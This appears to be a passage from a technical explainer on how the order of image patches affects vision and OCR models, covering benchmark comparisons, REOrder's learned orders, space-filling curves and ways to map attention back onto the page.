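| Pages | DeepSeek-OCR | DeepSeek-OCR 2 | Unlimited OCR |
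|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Newspapers | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| Magazines | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Textbooks | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| Exam papers | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Notes | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Books | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Research reports | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

The model without a learned order did better on most document types, including newspapers and magazines. So a learned order isn't necessary for this level of accuracy. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit, though, because Yin and colleagues didn't train DeepSeek-OCR 2 on their new samples. The first row uses the benchmark maintainers' figures for the two DeepSeek models. By those figures, the overall score rose from 87.01 to 89.17, a gain of 2.2 points instead of the 3.7 DeepSeek reported.

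Later results support the same conclusion. *Jina-OCR-v1* (Xiao, 2026) also builds on the first DeepSeek-OCR's encoder and scores 91.14 on the newer OmniDocBench v1.6, where DeepSeek-OCR 2 scores 90.25. In another comparison, *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reports a slightly higher score for the first DeepSeek-OCR (73.99) than for DeepSeek-OCR 2 (73.01). By September 2026, the best v1.6 score in the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) was 96.87.

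Two other experiments isolate order better, but neither tests an encoder like DeepSeek's. *AnchorPrune* (2026), which describes a method for discarding image tokens, gave a decoder the same 64 tokens in two orders. The decoder did better with raster order than with the order in which the method had selected the tokens, scoring 28.9 versus 26.9 on OCRBench and 56.1 versus 55.5 on TextVQA. As in the shuffle tests, the decoder had learned from raster sequences, so the result mostly shows that it does better with a familiar order.

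*Beyond Static Visual Tokens* (2026) trains a model to call up parts of the image one after another while it reasons, in an order that depends on the question. With the same patches, the learned order modestly raised accuracy on MathVista, from 63.1% to 65.4%. This order affects when the model returns to parts of the image, not how the image first enters the decoder.

### Six fixed orders in four models

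Kutscher and colleagues, who developed REOrder, began by comparing fixed orders. Besides row by row (raster) and column by column, they tried four others, shown here on a 4 × 4 image:

```
Hilbert          spiral           diagonal         snake
 0  1 14 15       0  1  2  3       0  1  3  6       0  1  5  6
 3  2 13 12      11 12 13  4       2  4  7 10       2  4  7 12
 4  7  8 11      10 15 14  5       5  8 11 13       3  8 11 13
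 5  6  9 10       9  8  7  6       9 12 14 15       9 10 14 15
```

The Hilbert curve always moves to an adjacent patch and finishes one small square before it enters the next, so patches that are close in the sequence are usually close in the image.

They trained image classifiers on ImageNet-1K and on Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite images. The Vision Transformer reached about 37.5% and 46.5% whatever the order, as expected from full two-way attention, which is permutation-equivariant. The other three models avoid comparing all pairs of tokens in a long sequence, and their shortcuts make them depend on order:

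- Longformer restricts most attention to a window along the sequence, so the order determines which patches fall within the same window.
- Transformer-XL processes the sequence in segments and keeps earlier segments as memory. Its attention scores also depend on how far apart two tokens are in the sequence.
- Mamba has no attention. It updates a running state one patch at a time:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

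Here x_t is the patch at step t, h_t is the state after that step, and A_t and B_t determine how much of the old state and the new patch to keep. A different order therefore produces a different series of states. The same may be true of Qwen3.5's linear-attention layers.

No order was best for every model and dataset. On ImageNet, column order raised Transformer-XL's accuracy by 1.92 points over raster order, while spiral order lowered it by 6.43. Longformer gained up to 1.83 points from other orders. Mamba did worse with every order except row and column, probably because the version tested scans the image in four directions and relies on a regular grid.

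Transformer-XL reached 39.07% when the patch order changed randomly with every training batch, about 15 points lower than with the spiral order. Random orders affect LLaVA models much less, but their encoder has already added position information to each patch.

### Searching for a better order

An image of 196 patches has more than 10^365 possible orders, so REOrder learns a score z for each place in the grid and samples orders from the scores. If s_1 is the score of the patch that comes first in an order, s_2 the score of the second and so on, the probability of that order is

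$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+\dots+e^{s_n}} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+\dots+e^{s_n}} \times \dots \times \frac{e^{s_n}}{e^{s_n}}$$

Each factor is a softmax over the scores of the patches not yet placed. With three patches scored 1, 0 and −1, the order from highest to lowest has a probability of 49%, and the reverse order has a probability of 2%.

The search starts from a fixed order. Kutscher and colleagues looked for a good starting order by measuring how well a file compressor shrinks the patch sequence, but found that compressibility predicts accuracy poorly. During training, the method samples one order for each batch and applies it to every image in the batch. It then uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to make that order more likely if the classifier's loss is lower than its recent average, and less likely otherwise. The randomness then fades until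 one order remains for all images.

| Model | Gain on ImageNet-1K (points) | Gain on satellite images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 2.20 on average, up to 3.01 | 9.32 on average, up to 13.35 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.70 on average, up to 1.50 | 1.10 over column order, its best fixed order |
| Longformer | None | None |

According to the detailed results, the gains of 3.01 and 13.35 points are over Mamba's accuracy with the Hilbert and diagonal orders, from which those searches started. The abstract describes them as gains over row order. Mamba did poorly with both starting orders, so the search may have recovered losses that row order would have avoided. REOrder's runs also used different learning-rate settings, which could account for part of the gains.

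Another experiment with Transformer-XL, without mirrored training images, suggests that the search doesn't get far from its starting point. Starting from raster order, the search raised accuracy from 57.95% to 59.53%. Starting from the Hilbert curve, it raised accuracy from 50.29% to 53.22%, still well below raster order without any search. The search was short, and its most random sampling lasted only one pass through the data.

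Kutscher and colleagues show that the patches of a keyboard move to the end of the learned order. But the final order is the same for every image, so it can't adapt to where the keyboard is in each one. It more likely ends with the positions where subjects usually appear, much as the concentric order ends with the centre.

### Using other orders without a search

Full two-way attention can also benefit from scan orders if they enter the attention scores. Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves for Small and Limited Data*, multiply the score between two patches by a factor that shrinks with their distance along a curve:

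$$M_{ij} = \gamma^{|i-j|}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Averaging the factors from eight curves, including the Hilbert curve, keeps a strong connection between patches that are close together on several curves. In models fine-tuned on small datasets, this method raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points on average and 8.7 on single tasks. Small models trained from scratch on ImageNet gained at most 0.9 points, which suggests that a model can learn these relations by itself if it has enough data.

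DeepSeek later used a fixed order in a general model, DeepSeek V4. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 多模态开源，我们把它的视觉链路拆了一遍*, a walk-through of the model's vision code, reports that V4 interleaves neighbouring rows of image tokens and pads the sequence to multiples of four. If the tokens alternate between the two rows, four consecutive tokens cover a 2 × 2 square instead of a strip. Many V4 layers compress tokens in groups of four, so this layout would keep each group compact, though 郑 cautions that the code doesn't establish this purpose. V4 also widens attention within an image in both directions, so it doesn't rely on order alone.

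### Laying attention back on the page

With REOrder or V4, each token still represents a known part of the image, so drawing an attention map only requires putting the weights back in their original places, after removing any padding in V4's case.

The query tokens of DeepSeek-OCR 2 have no places in the grid. A program that arranged 256 of their attention weights in a 16 × 16 square would produce a picture that looks like an attention map but needn't correspond to the page. A usable map requires a second set of weights. If a_k is the decoder's attention on query token k, and B_kj is the share of that token's content that comes from image token j, the map is

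$$M_j = \sum_k a_k B_{kj}$$

B is hard to find because content reaches a query token through many layers, partly by way of earlier query tokens. The attention weights of one encoder layer would miss most of these routes. Attention rollout would include them, and the mask wouldn't bias the result towards the top of the page, since all image tokens are equally visible. But rollout would leave out the value vectors and feed-forward layers.

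Even an exact B would lead back only to image tokens, and Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that these tokens can encode the arrangement of objects elsewhere in the picture. Erasure avoids both problems if it covers parts of the page before the encoder processes them. It could also test the claim about reading order. If covering successive paragraphs mainly changes successive query tokens, including across a column break, the encoder has learned the text's reading order.
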